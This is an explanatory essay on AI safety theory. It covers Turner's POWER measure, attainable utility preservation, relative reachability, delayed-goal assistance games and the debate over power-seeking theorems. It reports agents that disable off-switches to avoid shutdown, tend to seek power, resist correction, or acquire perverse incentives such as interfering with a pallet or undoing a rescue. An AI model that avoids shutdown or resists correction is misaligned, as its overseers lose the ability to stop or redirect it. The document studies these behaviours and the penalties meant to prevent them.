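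Turner considers worst-case regret too restrictive for environments with forks. In his own version of the fork, one branch intuitively destroys fewer options than the other, but the worst-case regret is 1 for both, so it gives the agent no reason to choose the better branch. An average over goals can distinguish them because it also counts the goals for which the extra options are useful.

### When the goal arrives late

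The waiting fork is a small example of what Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) call a delayed-specification assistance game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. A person and an assistant both observe the state of the world, but only the person knows the true reward function, while the assistant has a probability distribution over what it might be. At some time t the person communicates the whole reward function, and from then on the assistant acts optimally for it. Until then the assistant learns nothing about the goal and must choose a "prefix policy" to follow. One of the paper's examples is an Uber driver with no passenger, who can park where they could quickly reach a range of likely customers.

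The assistant's objective is to maximise expected true reward, with no separate preference for keeping options open. At time t it learns the goal R, and from then on it can obtain the optimal value V\*_R of the state it has reached. Any value it gave up under R by reaching that state is lost. Before time t the assistant doesn't know which goal in the distribution it will learn, so it has to weight the value it gives up under each goal by that goal's probability.

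Turner and colleagues prove that the normalised expected value of a prefix policy is the sum of two terms:

(1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)]

R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and POWER is a state's normalised optimal value, averaged over goals and excluding the state's own reward. In the waiting fork, t is 1. Multiplying by 10 undoes the normalisation and gives a first term of 0.45 for committing and 0 for waiting, and a second term of 4.05 for committing and 5.4 for waiting. By committing, the assistant gains 0.45 in early reward and loses 1.35 in later attainable value, and this 1.35 is the quasi-option value from before.

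If every state has the same average reward, the first term is the same for all policies and the assistant should maximise the second. This would be true if the start state's reward also came from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Waiting would then sacrifice no reward on average, and the threshold at γ = ¾ would disappear. If instead every state has the same POWER, the assistant has no options to protect and should maximise average reward.

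The delay before the person speaks up can vary. If the agent knows it will learn the rewards after n steps, waiting is worth 6γⁿ. At γ = 0.9 this is 4.86 for two steps and 4.37 for three, so the agent should wait for two steps but not for three. Turner and colleagues focus on the case where the agent learns the rewards with a fixed probability p at each step. They recommend this model when only the average delay, 1/p, is known, because it adds the fewest assumptions about the timing. With a fixed p, the agent's prospects at a given state also don't depend on how long it has already waited.

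This makes the game much easier to solve. The assistant can act as if it were in an ordinary MDP with discount rate (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V\*_R(s)]

In the fork at γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 6 at the start and 5 at P or G. The start therefore has a reward of 6p, and P and G each have ½(1 − p) + 5p = ½ + 4.5p. The agent can stay in any of the three forever, so it should wait if 6p > ½ + 4.5p, or p > ⅓.

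The reward can also be written in an equivalent form that resembles a penalty for side effects. The assistant receives R̄(s) minus p/(1 − p) times the average optimal value it has lost compared with some baseline policy. If the baseline is to wait at the start, moving to P loses 6 − 5 = 1. At p = ⅓ the multiplier is ½, so the penalty is ½, which cancels P's average reward. The penalty grows as the person becomes more likely to reveal the goal soon. Turner mistakenly writes in his thesis that the multiplier becomes infinite as p approaches 0, when it in fact approaches 0. An assistant that will probably never learn the true goal has little use for the ability to pursue it, so it should maximise R̄.

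The paper tests Turner's penalty method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in two small gridworlds. In one, Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a target. In the other, Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. Turner and colleagues let an AUP agent and an ordinary agent act for ten steps, then switched both to the optimal policy for a goal neither had seen.

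Over 1,000 random goals in Options, the AUP agent scored higher on 780, with an average lead of 15.59. That lead was modest, given that no goal was worth more than 250 at the discount rate used. In Damage, the agent scored higher on only 493, with an average lead of 1.22. The researchers could not explain why the results differed between the two environments.

Another test used a goal that rewards the target and penalises the side effect, followed by its reverse. On the goal itself, the AUP agent led the ordinary agent by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, which is unsurprising because it was designed to pass these tests. On the reverse goal it trailed by only 2 and 20. A fixed policy can't do well on both a goal and its reverse, but an agent that a supervisor will redirect can come close to doing so if it has kept both achievable. In Options, the AUP agent could still push the crate into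 the corner after ten steps, whereas the ordinary agent couldn't get the crate out of it.

The result of such a game depends heavily on the distribution over goals. Suppose the agent in the fork believes that P's reward lies between ½ and 1 and G's between 0 and ½. It is still quite uncertain about both rewards, but nothing it learns could make it prefer G, so it should go to P at once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify in practice. They suggest that existing methods for avoiding side effects work reasonably well whatever the distribution, but they don't derive any of these methods as a solution to the game.

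The model also assumes that the agent cannot influence when the person speaks or whether the correction takes effect. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may resist correction or wander beyond people's reach. A state from which the agent could achieve many goals is useful to the person only if they can still tell the agent which one to pursue.

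## Two rooms with different numbers of exits

In the fork, the agent has no further choices after it moves to P or G. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues study an environment where some branches leave the agent more choices than others. From the start, the agent can move to a dead end, Z, or to the entrance of either of two rooms, and it can never return. From an entrance, it can go to either of that room's two states.

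- In the left room, which contains A and B, the agent can stay at A or cross to B, but from B it must go straight back to A.
- In the right room, which contains C and D, it can stay at either state or cross to the other.

The right room seems to give the agent the most control over its future, and it also has the highest POWER, a measure defined by Turner and colleagues. But a difference in POWER is not an opportunity cost. An agent can give up a lot of reward by choosing one state over another with equal POWER, and moving to the state with more POWER can give up all the reward available under some goals.

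### How much POWER each state has

POWER builds on the view, common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. V\*_R(s) measures how well an agent at s can achieve the single goal R, so Turner and colleagues average it over many goals, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

The expectation E averages over reward functions, so POWER depends on which goals one considers and how likely each is. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects it at s whatever it does next. Every remaining reward arrives at least one step later, and dividing by γ cancels that first step of discounting. Multiplying by 1 − γ normalises the total to an average reward per step. By the Bellman equation, the result equals the normalised value of the best available next step, averaged over goals.

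Let each state's reward be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. An agent at Z receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages ½ over the distribution, so Z has a POWER of 0.5.

An agent at C can go to whichever of C and D has the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two draws averages ⅔, as in the waiting fork, so C has a POWER of about 0.67. With n resting places to choose from, its POWER would be n/(n + 1).

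A lies between the two. On the next step, the agent can stay at A or cross to B, so it collects the larger of two rewards, ⅔ on average. On the step after that, it is at A again in either case and collects ½ on average. The two averages then alternate for ever, and the discounted average of the sequence is

POWER(A) = (⅔ + γ · ½)/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.59

| State | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|
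| Z | 5 | 0.5 |
| A | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| C | 6.5 | 0.67 |

The discount rate affects only A's POWER. For a very impatient agent, A is as good as C because both offer two next states. As γ approaches 1, A's POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. The entrance to each room has the same successors as A or C, so it has the same POWER. Going right therefore leads to more POWER than going left, and going left leads to more than entering Z.

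Counting the states the agent can reach would miss the difference between the rooms, because the count is two from both A and C, however many steps we allow. Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, would miss it too, since in a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. POWER differs because it also depends on how long the agent can remain in the state it prefers.

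POWER assumes the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the person has the power to win. In their example, one state leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, the second state has the higher POWER, ¾ against ⅔. An agent that has learnt by trial and error will know only one of the three final states, so for that agent the second state is worth ½.

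### Gains and losses that cancel

In the terminal fork, P and G each have a POWER of 0.5, so moving to one instead of the other makes no difference to POWER. Yet the average value gap between them, as found earlier, is ⅓ · 1/(1 − γ), or 3.33. P is worth more under half of the goals and G under the other half, by the same average amount. These differences cancel if we average the values before comparing the states, but not if we average the absolute gap for each goal. Turner calls this average absolute gap attainable utility distance. If the goals come from a continuous distribution, it is zero only when the two states, or two distributions over states, are the same. The penalty in attainable utility preservation estimates this distance from a sample of goals.

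In the opposite case, the agent chooses the right room, which has higher POWER, over Z. If the goal rewards only Z, going right has a net loss of 9, which is all the agent could have obtained, as with the wrong turn at the fork. Less extreme goals can also favour Z. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.9, Z is worth more than the entrance to the right room for 35 per cent of goals.

Averaged over all goals, choosing the right entrance over Z gains 2.34 where the entrance is better and loses 0.84 where Z is better. The gain minus the loss, 1.5, is the difference in average optimal value, and their sum, 3.18, is the attainable utility distance. By this distance, Z is slightly closer to the right entrance than P is to G, even though the right entrance has more POWER than Z, while P and G have equal POWER.

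Turner proves an inequality that connects the two quantities. For any two states x and y,

E|V\*_R(x) − V\*_R(y)| ≥ |E[V\*_R(x)] − E[V\*_R(y)]|

The average absolute gap is at least as large as the absolute difference in average optimal value, because gaps of opposite sign cancel when the difference is taken between averages. The same holds for two distributions over next states, with expected values in place of values. In the examples, the average absolute gaps are 3.33 and 3.18, and the corresponding absolute differences are 0 and 1.5.

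Turner presents this as a bound in terms of POWER, though the right-hand side also includes the rewards of x and y. If those rewards have the same average, they cancel, and the opportunity cost is at least γ/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER. For Z and the right entrance, this is 9 × (⅔ − ½) = 1.5. If the two states have equal POWER, the bound is zero, so the opportunity cost may be zero too.

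The two sides are equal when one state is at least as good as the other under every goal. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either wait at the fork or move to P. Waiting leaves both P and G available, so it is at least as good as moving to P under every goal, and better whenever G has the higher reward. Averaged over goals, moving to P loses ⅔ − ½ = ⅙ per step, which equals the loss of POWER. Between P and G, by contrast, the average gap per step is ⅓ and the difference in POWER is zero.

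### What "most reward functions" means

The POWER values above depend on the uniform distribution. If the agent's goal were certain to reward only Z, then Z would have a POWER of 1 and both rooms would have a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore use the similarity between the rooms to find a sense in which the right room offers more, whatever the distribution.

For any goal that makes the left entrance worth more than the right one, we can create a new goal by swapping the rewards of the two entrances, of A and C, and of B and D. Whatever an agent can do in the left room, it can also do in the right room by moving between the corresponding states. The right entrance is therefore worth at least as much under the new goal as the left entrance was under the old one. The left entrance is worth at most what the right entrance was before, because the left room offers only some of the paths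 that the right room does. So the right entrance is worth more than the left under the new goal.

Swapping the rewards again restores the original goal, so no two goals that favour the left room can share a partner. Therefore, at least as many goals favour the right room as the left. The argument doesn't work in reverse because an agent can stay at D but not at B.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a goal as the list of every way to assign its rewards to the states, and they define the orbit of a probability distribution over goals in the same way. A claim holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its opposite. Ties count for neither side.

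A majority in this sense can be narrow, or even a tie. The environment has eight states: the start, Z, the two entrances and A to D. If the goal gives a reward of 1 in a single state, its orbit has eight members. The two rooms tie, because going right is best for three members and going left is best for another three. Entering Z is best for one, and the last rewards only the start, so the agent's choice doesn't matter.

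Suppose instead that the goal gives a reward of 1 in two states. The orbit has 28 members, and at γ = 0.9, going right is the single best move for 10, going left for 8 and entering Z for 7. Left and right tie for best in the other 3. Going right is best more often than going left because of the two goals that reward B and either C or D.

The theorem about which action is best also requires, in essence, that the agent have no other way into either room, so that exchanging the rooms' rewards affects nothing else. Without this condition, the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, an agent with γ = 1 and uniformly distributed rewards can go north, to a state with a POWER of ¾, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of ⅔. Going north-east is optimal with probability ⅔, and going north is optimal with probability ⅓.

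A second theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Only the states or cycles where these agents can end up matter, so the branches need not match step by step. For most goals, in the same sense of "most" as before, such agents end up in the branch with the larger set of cycles. With uniform rewards, the right room is best for about 47 per cent of goals, the left room for 29 per cent and Z for 24 per cent. Models of AI agents often represent shutdown as a dead end like Z, and Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

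### Does counting options predict behaviour?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that theorems of this kind reveal little about what an agent will do. Two of his objections concern the counting. In the first, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Every state in it leads directly to every other, and each stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

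Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, their designers could remove the danger by building Dreamland. If agents would regard all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict behaviour well, which undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state.

The second answer seems more plausible, and we can see what it involves by calculating POWER. If the agent can also stay put, a Dreamland of 100 states with independent uniform rewards has a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99. If all 100 states share one reward, it has a POWER of ½, the same as Z. The theorem remains true when the reward is shared, but its "most" counts every rearrangement of such a goal, and most of these give the dream states different rewards. The result therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, and on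 whether plausible goals distinguish between them. The value gap for a particular goal depends less on these choices. If the goal rewards only C, an agent that enters Dreamland gives up all the reward it could have had, whether Dreamland has one state or a hundred.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on rearrangements of it. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Only one in eight rearrangements keeps the 3 at the shutdown state. That proportion would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals, but training may make some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime,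 but does little to make the person a criminal.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that their majority counts every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. In his thesis, Turner extends the results to agents that don't find optimal policies, if changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. This answers the objection that real agents rarely act optimally, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's, because the extended theorems count parameter settings, and training doesn't pick those at random either.

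The best reply comes from Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). For Tarsney, treating all rearrangements as equally likely expresses our ignorance of an agent's goals and doesn't imply that the agent nearly had different ones. Someone who knows nothing about what an agent wants has no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, but can still make some predictions. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI agents are random or close to it. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much we know, and Thorstad thinks we know a good deal about an agent trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. Appealing to ignorance also doesn't solve the problem raised by Dreamland, since one still has to decide what counts as a separate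 outcome.

Tarsney also works out when having more options makes a difference, using finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome. He describes each position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, and that choice is never worse for any goal. In Turner's setting with discounting, no choice can be this safe, because a goal can reward being in the state that the agent passes up.

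When neither set contains the other, Tarsney's method of proof implies that each position is strictly better for some goal, so either choice is worse for some goal. Tarsney thinks most real choices are like this, with each action ruling out something that another would have allowed.

Tarsney then compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states, and finds that an extra option need not make agents more likely to choose a position. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙ or ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper option plus one more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down.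 The extra lottery benefits only agents that would go down anyway, so the odds stay at 50:50. He proves that the odds strictly favour the larger set if the relabelled copy lies wholly in its interior, and notes that some weaker conditions are also enough.

The philosopher Gallow gives a different reason for doubt. If an early action leaves more choices for later, more contingency plans begin with it, which makes an agent with random desires somewhat more likely to take it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent somewhat less likely to take it. Gallow says he has no idea which effect is stronger in a given decision.

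We can't rank some pairs of positions without knowing more about the agent's goals. If there are four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½ and leave the rest at ⅙ each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. Both patterns of preference are compatible with knowing nothing about which outcomes the agent likes, so Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents.

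Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power offers every possible lottery over outcomes, so an agent that cares only about final outcomes could not do better elsewhere. The agent may still have to give up a lot to reach that position. He expects these results to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can come close to absolute power.

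## Gridworld agents penalised for changing what they could attain

States with equal POWER can differ greatly in value for particular goals, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares states goal by goal and then averages the results. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed AUP for designers who expect to get a reward function wrong at first and to correct it after seeing the agent act. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine before the designers correct its reward function, it may no longer be able to achieve the corrected goal.

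### From value gaps to a penalty

The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and picks one action that counts as doing nothing. In the form that Turner uses later in his thesis, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q\*_i(s, a) − Q\*_i(s, do nothing)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, Q\*_i is the optimal action value for goal i, and λ is the penalty's weight. Turner suggests loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how badly specified R might be.

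The auxiliary reward for being in s appears in both action values and cancels. By the Bellman equation, each term is then

γ · |E[V\*_i(s′)] after a − E[V\*_i(s′)] after doing nothing|

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action by the discounted gap in value between where the action leads and where inaction leads, averaged over the auxiliary goals. If any action has a positive penalty at state s, opportunity cost exists there, because the results of two actions differ in value under at least one goal. A penalty of zero doesn't rule it out, since the designer may have left out the goals under which the values differ.

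For two distributions over states, Δ and Δ′, the attainable utility distance that the penalty estimates is

d(Δ, Δ′) = average over R of |E_Δ[V\*_R(s)] − E_Δ′[V\*_R(s)]|

If the auxiliary goals are drawn independently from the distribution over R, the expected penalty is λγ times the distance d between T(s, a) and T(s, do nothing). This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if doing nothing leaves the world as it is, an agent can't lower the total expected penalty for a large change, before discounting, by splitting it into small steps.

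Taking the absolute gap for each goal matters when an agent swaps some options for others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. The agent loses some reachable states and gains others, so its empowerment could stay the same. A penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero, even though the sushi was destroyed.

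Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives an idea of how many goals the estimate needs. With rewards between 0 and 1, each term lies between 0 and B = γ/(1 − γ). For n independent goals,

P(the sample average is off by δB or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nδ²)

The designer needs 185 goals to be 95 per cent sure of an error below a tenth of B, regardless of the number of states. With the 30 goals of the original experiments, the designer can be equally sure of an error below a quarter of B, while five goals guarantee very little. These figures are for a single state and action. Keeping the error below a tenth of B for 1,000 state–action pairs at once, with the same confidence, takes 530 goals. All these figures assume that the agent knows the optimal values exactly.

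The guarantee is much better for moves that the agent can easily undo. If the agent can travel with certainty between the two outcomes, in either direction, in one step, the earlier bound on value gaps limits each term to γ. At γ = 0.9 this limit is a tenth of B, so even a badly chosen sample can't make such a move look catastrophic.

### The price of entering P

In the waiting fork, the agent can enter P, enter G or do nothing, which leaves it at the start. This example uses two auxiliary goals, "be at P" and "be at G", each of which gives a reward of 1 per step in its own state and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the action values at the start are as follows.

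| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Enter P for good | Enter P with a way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at P | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Be at G | 8.1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Average absolute change | 0 | 4.5 | 0.855 |

Doing nothing uses up one step, so the value for each goal is 8.1 rather than 9. If the agent enters P and cannot leave, the value for the first goal rises by 0.9 and the value for the second falls by 8.1, so the penalty is 4.5λ. If the agent can step back to the start, the value for the second goal falls by only 0.81 and the penalty is 0.855λ.

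Now suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per step at P. Once the agent is there, staying is the same as doing nothing, so it incurs no further penalty. If the agent can't leave P, entering is worth 9 − 4.5λ and waiting at the start forever is worth 0, so the agent enters only if λ is below 2. If it can return, it enters if λ is below about 10.5. Between those two values of λ, the agent enters P only if it can return.

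The result depends on both goals being in the auxiliary set. If the only auxiliary goal were "be at P", the penalty would be 0.9λ in both versions of the fork, and permanently losing G would add nothing to it. Worse, the entire penalty would be for becoming better able to reach P.

The original version of AUP also divides the summed changes by the summed values of doing nothing, so that the overall scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the penalty. In the fork, the scaled penalty for entering P is λ/(2γ) if the agent enters permanently and λ(1 − γ²)/(2γ) if it can return. The first is 1/(1 − γ²) times the second, or about 1.3 times at γ = 0.5, 5.3 times at γ = 0.9 and 125 times at γ = 0.996.

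### The original experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small grids in which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Two of them were Options, with its crate and corner, and Damage, with its pacing person. The others were:

- Correction, where the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent can't reach its target without doing so, and the best outcome is that it lets itself be switched off.
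- Offset, where the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the belt destroys it. The side effect is putting the vase back afterwards.
- Interference, where a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should reach its target without stopping the pallet.

Completing the task earned a reward of 1. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 from the score only, and the agent never observed this penalty. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

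The main AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. Three variants each changed one design choice. The first compared its position with the starting state, the second compared it with a history in which it had never acted, and the third counted only losses in what it could attain. A model-free version learned from experience and compared single actions without looking ahead. Turner and colleagues also ran an ordinary agent with no penalty and one that used relative reachability, an earlier penalty from Krakovna and co-authors.

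| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
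| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent in the bottom row has no penalty, so it has no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet. Offset and Interference therefore test for harm that the penalty itself causes. All the penalised agents passed Options and Damage, but they differed in whether they let themselves be switched off and whether the penalty gave them bad new incentives. Each gridworld has a single layout, built to show one kind of mistake, so a pass means only that the agent avoided that mistake in that layout.

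When λ was above 1, the model-free agent never reached the target. The auxiliary goals give no reward after the episode ends, so ending it reduces all their values to zero. The scaled penalty is then exactly λ, and the net reward for reaching the target is 1 − λ. When λ was small, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if the agent's first useful plan is also harmless. In the fork without a way back, the agent starts acting when λ drops below 2, and its action is irreversible.

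Low values of γ made the agent less likely to move at all, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. In the fork, for example, stepping into P at γ = 0.5 gives up nearly as much when the agent can return as when it can't. The best γ in Options was about 0.996. Above that, performance fell because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

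### Why random goals were enough

Surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if optimal values for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They conclude that the values are correlated, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

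The fork suggests a slightly different explanation. Suppose each goal assigns P and G independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and assigns the start a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, entering P permanently lowers the attainable value for 45 per cent of goals, by 2.7 on average. The chance that five random goals include at least one whose attainable value falls is 95 per cent. If the agent can step back, the attainable value falls by at most 0.81 for any goal. Averaged over all goals, the penalty is about 1.53λ for the irreversible move and 0.44λ for the reversible one.

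This requires only that the same few actions make a large difference to many of the sampled goals. None of those goals has to resemble the right goal, and their values don't have to rise and fall together, because the penalty counts changes in either direction. For example, an agent that wedges a crate into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the crate is somewhere else, and a random goal's highest rewards may well be in those states.

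Turner claimed more broadly in a forum discussion that "the long arms of opportunity cost and instrumental convergence" might allow designers to use random goals even for advanced agents. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that power and resources are useful for most goals. If it holds, an action that greatly changes an agent's power also changes how well the agent could achieve almost any goal, so it produces a large penalty whichever goals the designer draws. This is plausible for taking over a factory but less clear for breaking a vase, which affects few goals other than those about vases.

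Krakovna doubted that random goals would work outside gridworlds. If a random goal assigns a reward to every detailed state of the real world, most of the variation in reward will come from details such as the positions of air molecules. Turner replied that the version he had in mind for the real world would score the agent's observations rather than world states. That avoids the problem with air molecules but leaves open whether random scores over observations reflect anything people care about.

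The designer can instead choose the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned to penalise it during a more ambitious task. The agent would then avoid damaging vases and equipment without the designer having to list every accident. A commenter on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objected that measuring impact on people seems to require a detailed understanding of human values, and that an agent with that understanding might not need the penalty. Another commenter answered that errors matter less here, because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal may do something catastrophic, while one that preserves its ability to pursue that goal will probably preserve much the same things as it would with the right goal.

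### Counting gains as well as losses

AUP penalises an agent for becoming better at an auxiliary goal, which seems perverse. In the fork, such gains make up little of the penalty. Counting only losses would reduce the penalty for permanently entering P from 4.5λ to 4.05λ.

Whether the penalty counts absolute changes or only losses matters a great deal when doing nothing leads to shutdown. Suppose an agent that does nothing at the fork enters a dead end where each auxiliary goal has value 0. Entering P then raises the value for "be at P" from 0 to 9 and leaves "be at G" at 0. An agent that counts only losses escapes shutdown without penalty. With absolute changes, the penalty is 4.5λ, and an agent whose task gives a reward of 1 per step at P accepts shutdown if λ is above 2. Penalising absolute changes doesn't encourage the agent to shut itself down either. If doing nothing would have left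 it running at the fork, entering the dead end incurs a penalty of 8.1λ.

This is why relative reachability and the losses-only version of AUP failed Correction. Krakovna and colleagues also found that agents with the never-acted comparison disabled the switch if they counted only losses and left it alone if they counted all changes. This pattern didn't hold in another of their test environments, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They also note that counting all changes may lead the agent to avoid desirable ones.

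Relative reachability measures the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x, when transitions are deterministic, as the discount rate raised to the number of steps the agent needs. The penalty is the average, over all states, of

max(reachability from the baseline state − reachability from the current state, 0)

The three states at the fork are the start, P and G. With a discount rate of 0.9, the value for reaching each state from the start is 1 for the start itself and 0.9 for both P and G. If the agent enters P and can't leave, it can no longer reach the start or G, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63. If it can go back, the penalty is (0.1 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.06. With a discount rate of 1, the two penalties are 0.67 and 0, so only irreversible losses count.

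They compared this with a cruder measure, the unreachability of the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a version of the crate puzzle, moving the crate at all puts the original state out of reach, so the agent incurred no extra penalty for pushing it into the corner. The cruder measure failed with every baseline they tried. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed.

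The two successful measures, attainable utility and relative reachability, are closely related. If the designer uses one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 on reaching that state, attainable utility becomes reachability, provided the agent can't collect the reward twice. Either measure can count only losses or all changes. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five gridworlds once it had AUP's other design choices, so their table supports those choices rather than attainable utility over reachability. They claim that AUP's practical advantage is needing less computation, since it uses one value function per auxiliary goal, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states.

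Turner prefers attainable utility because he thinks people care about changes in what they can get, and what they can get may stay the same even if the world becomes very different. A commenter on his post gives the example of a pile of money that is out of reach on the Moon. If it moves to Alpha Centauri, the world is in a very different state, but nobody can buy any more or less. Relative reachability would count the loss of every state in which the money is on the Moon. AUP would too if its auxiliary goals were random rewards for complete states. It ignores the move only if the designer has chosen goals that don't depend on where the money is.

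### What the agent's position is compared with

Each of these penalties needs a baseline, and the simplest is the starting state. Suppose someone else is going to close a gate on the path from the fork to G after one step. If the agent waits at the start, the value of "be at G" falls from 9 to 0, and with the starting state as baseline the agent is penalised 4.05λ at every step for something it didn't do. If it can jam the gate open, it avoids the penalty. The agent in Interference stopped the pallet for the same reason. Krakovna and colleagues also found this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it.

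The starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change, and it also makes sense if people have already arranged the world as they like it. The two research groups report different effects on shutdown. In Correction, the agent using AUP with this baseline disabled the off-switch, while Krakovna and colleagues report that their agents left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline. The weight of the penalty probably explains the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it separately for each environment, trying values up to 300, and Turner and colleagues found that their agent also left the switch alone when their penalty weight, λ, was above 1.

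Comparing the agent's position with a history in which it never acted solves the problem of the gate, because the gate closes in that history too. But the agent then keeps being penalised for what it has done. If it enters P for good, the penalty is 4.5λ at every step, a discounted total of 45λ, and the move is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.2. A different problem arises if the agent can step back and the task gives a single reward for entering P. The agent can collect the reward and return to the start, where its position matches the baseline again and the penalty stops. In Offset, agents with this baseline rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if they had never acted.

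A different task reward can prevent this. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at P, leaving P means giving up that reward. In the fork with a way back, entering P and staying there are then worthwhile under exactly the same condition, that λ is below about 1.05, so an agent willing to go to P is also willing to stay. Undiscounted reachability also avoids the problem. Krakovna and colleagues observe that taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty, which leaves the agent with nothing to undo.

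AUP itself solves this by restarting the comparison at each step. The agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, taking everything it has done so far as given. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it, so putting the vase back doesn't cancel the penalty. The formula for R_AUP uses this stepwise baseline.

The penalty handles delayed effects less well. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Similarly, an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable its off-switch at the second, so the optimal values after acting and after doing nothing are almost the same. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is at most 1, when it should be 1/(1 − γ). The model-free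 agent failed Correction for this reason.

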